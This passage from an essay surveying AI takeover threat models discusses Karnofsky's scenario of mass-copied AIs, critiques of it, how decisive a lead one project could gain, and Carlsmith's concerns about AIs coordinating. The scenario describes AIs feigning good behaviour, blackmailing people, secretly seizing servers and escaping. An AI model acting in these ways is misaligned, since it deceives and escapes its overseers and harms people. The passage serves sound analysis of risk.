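His answer depends on the fact that training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Using estimates from a report by Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky calculates that the computers used to train the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces, including reserves, and roughly 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more AIs on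 each one.

Under the contest success function with m = 1, AIs with a tenth of humanity's forces have a 9% chance of winning. If they double their forces four times while humanity's stay the same, their chance rises to 62%. No individual AI has a rating advantage over a person in this calculation, so the increase comes entirely from numbers. Coordination might raise their chance further, and so might copies of the AIs already working inside companies and armies.

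Karnofsky expects the AIs to behave well while their numbers grow. They would need a safe base, which he calls an AI headquarters, to survive an attempt to shut them down. They might persuade or blackmail people into renting property and servers for them, or secretly take over a company's servers while appearing to do their normal work. From such a base they could recruit more people, develop weapons and break into other computers.

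He grants that people might see warning signs but compares the situation to a revolution, in which rebels avoid hopeless attacks and join together quickly once they see a chance of success. He also doubts that a balance of power between companies or governments would help if their AIs were willing to cooperate against people.

*Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario* calls this account somewhat dramatic because of its early date, the vast number of copies and the AI headquarters. The number of copies is an obvious weak point, since it would fall from a few hundred million to a few hundred thousand if the first human-level AI needed a thousand times as much computing power to run as Karnofsky assumes. Cheaper computing could later make up the difference, but people would have more time to prepare.

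### How far one system could pull ahead

Other critics doubt that any one project would get far enough ahead of the rest. Progress might come in many small steps, and *Against racing to AGI* argues that being one step ahead of a rival need not give a project a decisive advantage. If well-funded rivals can also steal the leader's model and know how to use it, they can keep catching up.

Shulman compares the dates of the first five nuclear powers' first bomb tests, which took place in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964. The gaps were three to eight years long, even though Soviet spies had penetrated the American project and Britain had taken part in it. Shulman thinks delays like these could let the leader secure a monopoly if AI sped up progress enough.

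This disagreement is largely about speed. If an AI project's ability doubles every d months and it leads by L months, its ability is

2^(L/d)

times its rival's. A six-month lead is worth a factor of 1.4 if ability doubles every year, and 64 if it doubles every month. An AI with a thousandth of humanity's resources, which needs a multiplier of 1,000 for an even chance, would have to be about ten doublings ahead. That is a lead of ten years at the slower rate and ten months at the faster one. If a rival can steal the model within two months, L never gets above two.

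*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) discusses several writers who expect an advantage to become decisive quickly, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He thinks a lead of months could be decisive if AIs rapidly improved themselves, and that the resulting military advantage would overcome even nuclear deterrents. Hendrycks and colleagues also think a superintelligence might give one state a monopoly on power, so they want rival states to deter any attempt to gain such a monopoly.

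Pimpale thinks a decisive advantage is less likely with current methods because training a large language model takes a long time and several projects could improve together over months or years. A new weapon might also fail when armies first use it.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) accepts that progress might be slow enough for states to adapt, but argues that analysts must also consider the possibility that one state gains a decisive advantage and replaces today's system of independent states with a hierarchy under its control. It also warns that uncertainty about who is ahead, and fear of falling behind, could destabilise relations between states.

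Even if no single AI could take over alone, people may still lose control to many AIs together. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Carlsmith says an AI has a unilateral advantage if it could take over without help from other AIs, and a group of AIs has a coordination advantage if they could take over by working together. He thinks people have a better chance of preventing the first, but one way to prevent it is to have powerful AIs restrain each other. If those AIs run much of the economy, cyber defence and the armed forces, they may be able to take over together. Monitoring or limiting communication between them might prevent this, although Carlsmith expects that to be difficult with very intelligent systems.

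The AIs might not need to cooperate. A war or natural disaster could give many of them a reason to seize power at about the same time, or one AI's attempt could encourage others. If two AIs escaped six months apart, people might regain control after the first escape before they had to deal with the second, but if the escapes were only days apart, they would have to deal with both at once.
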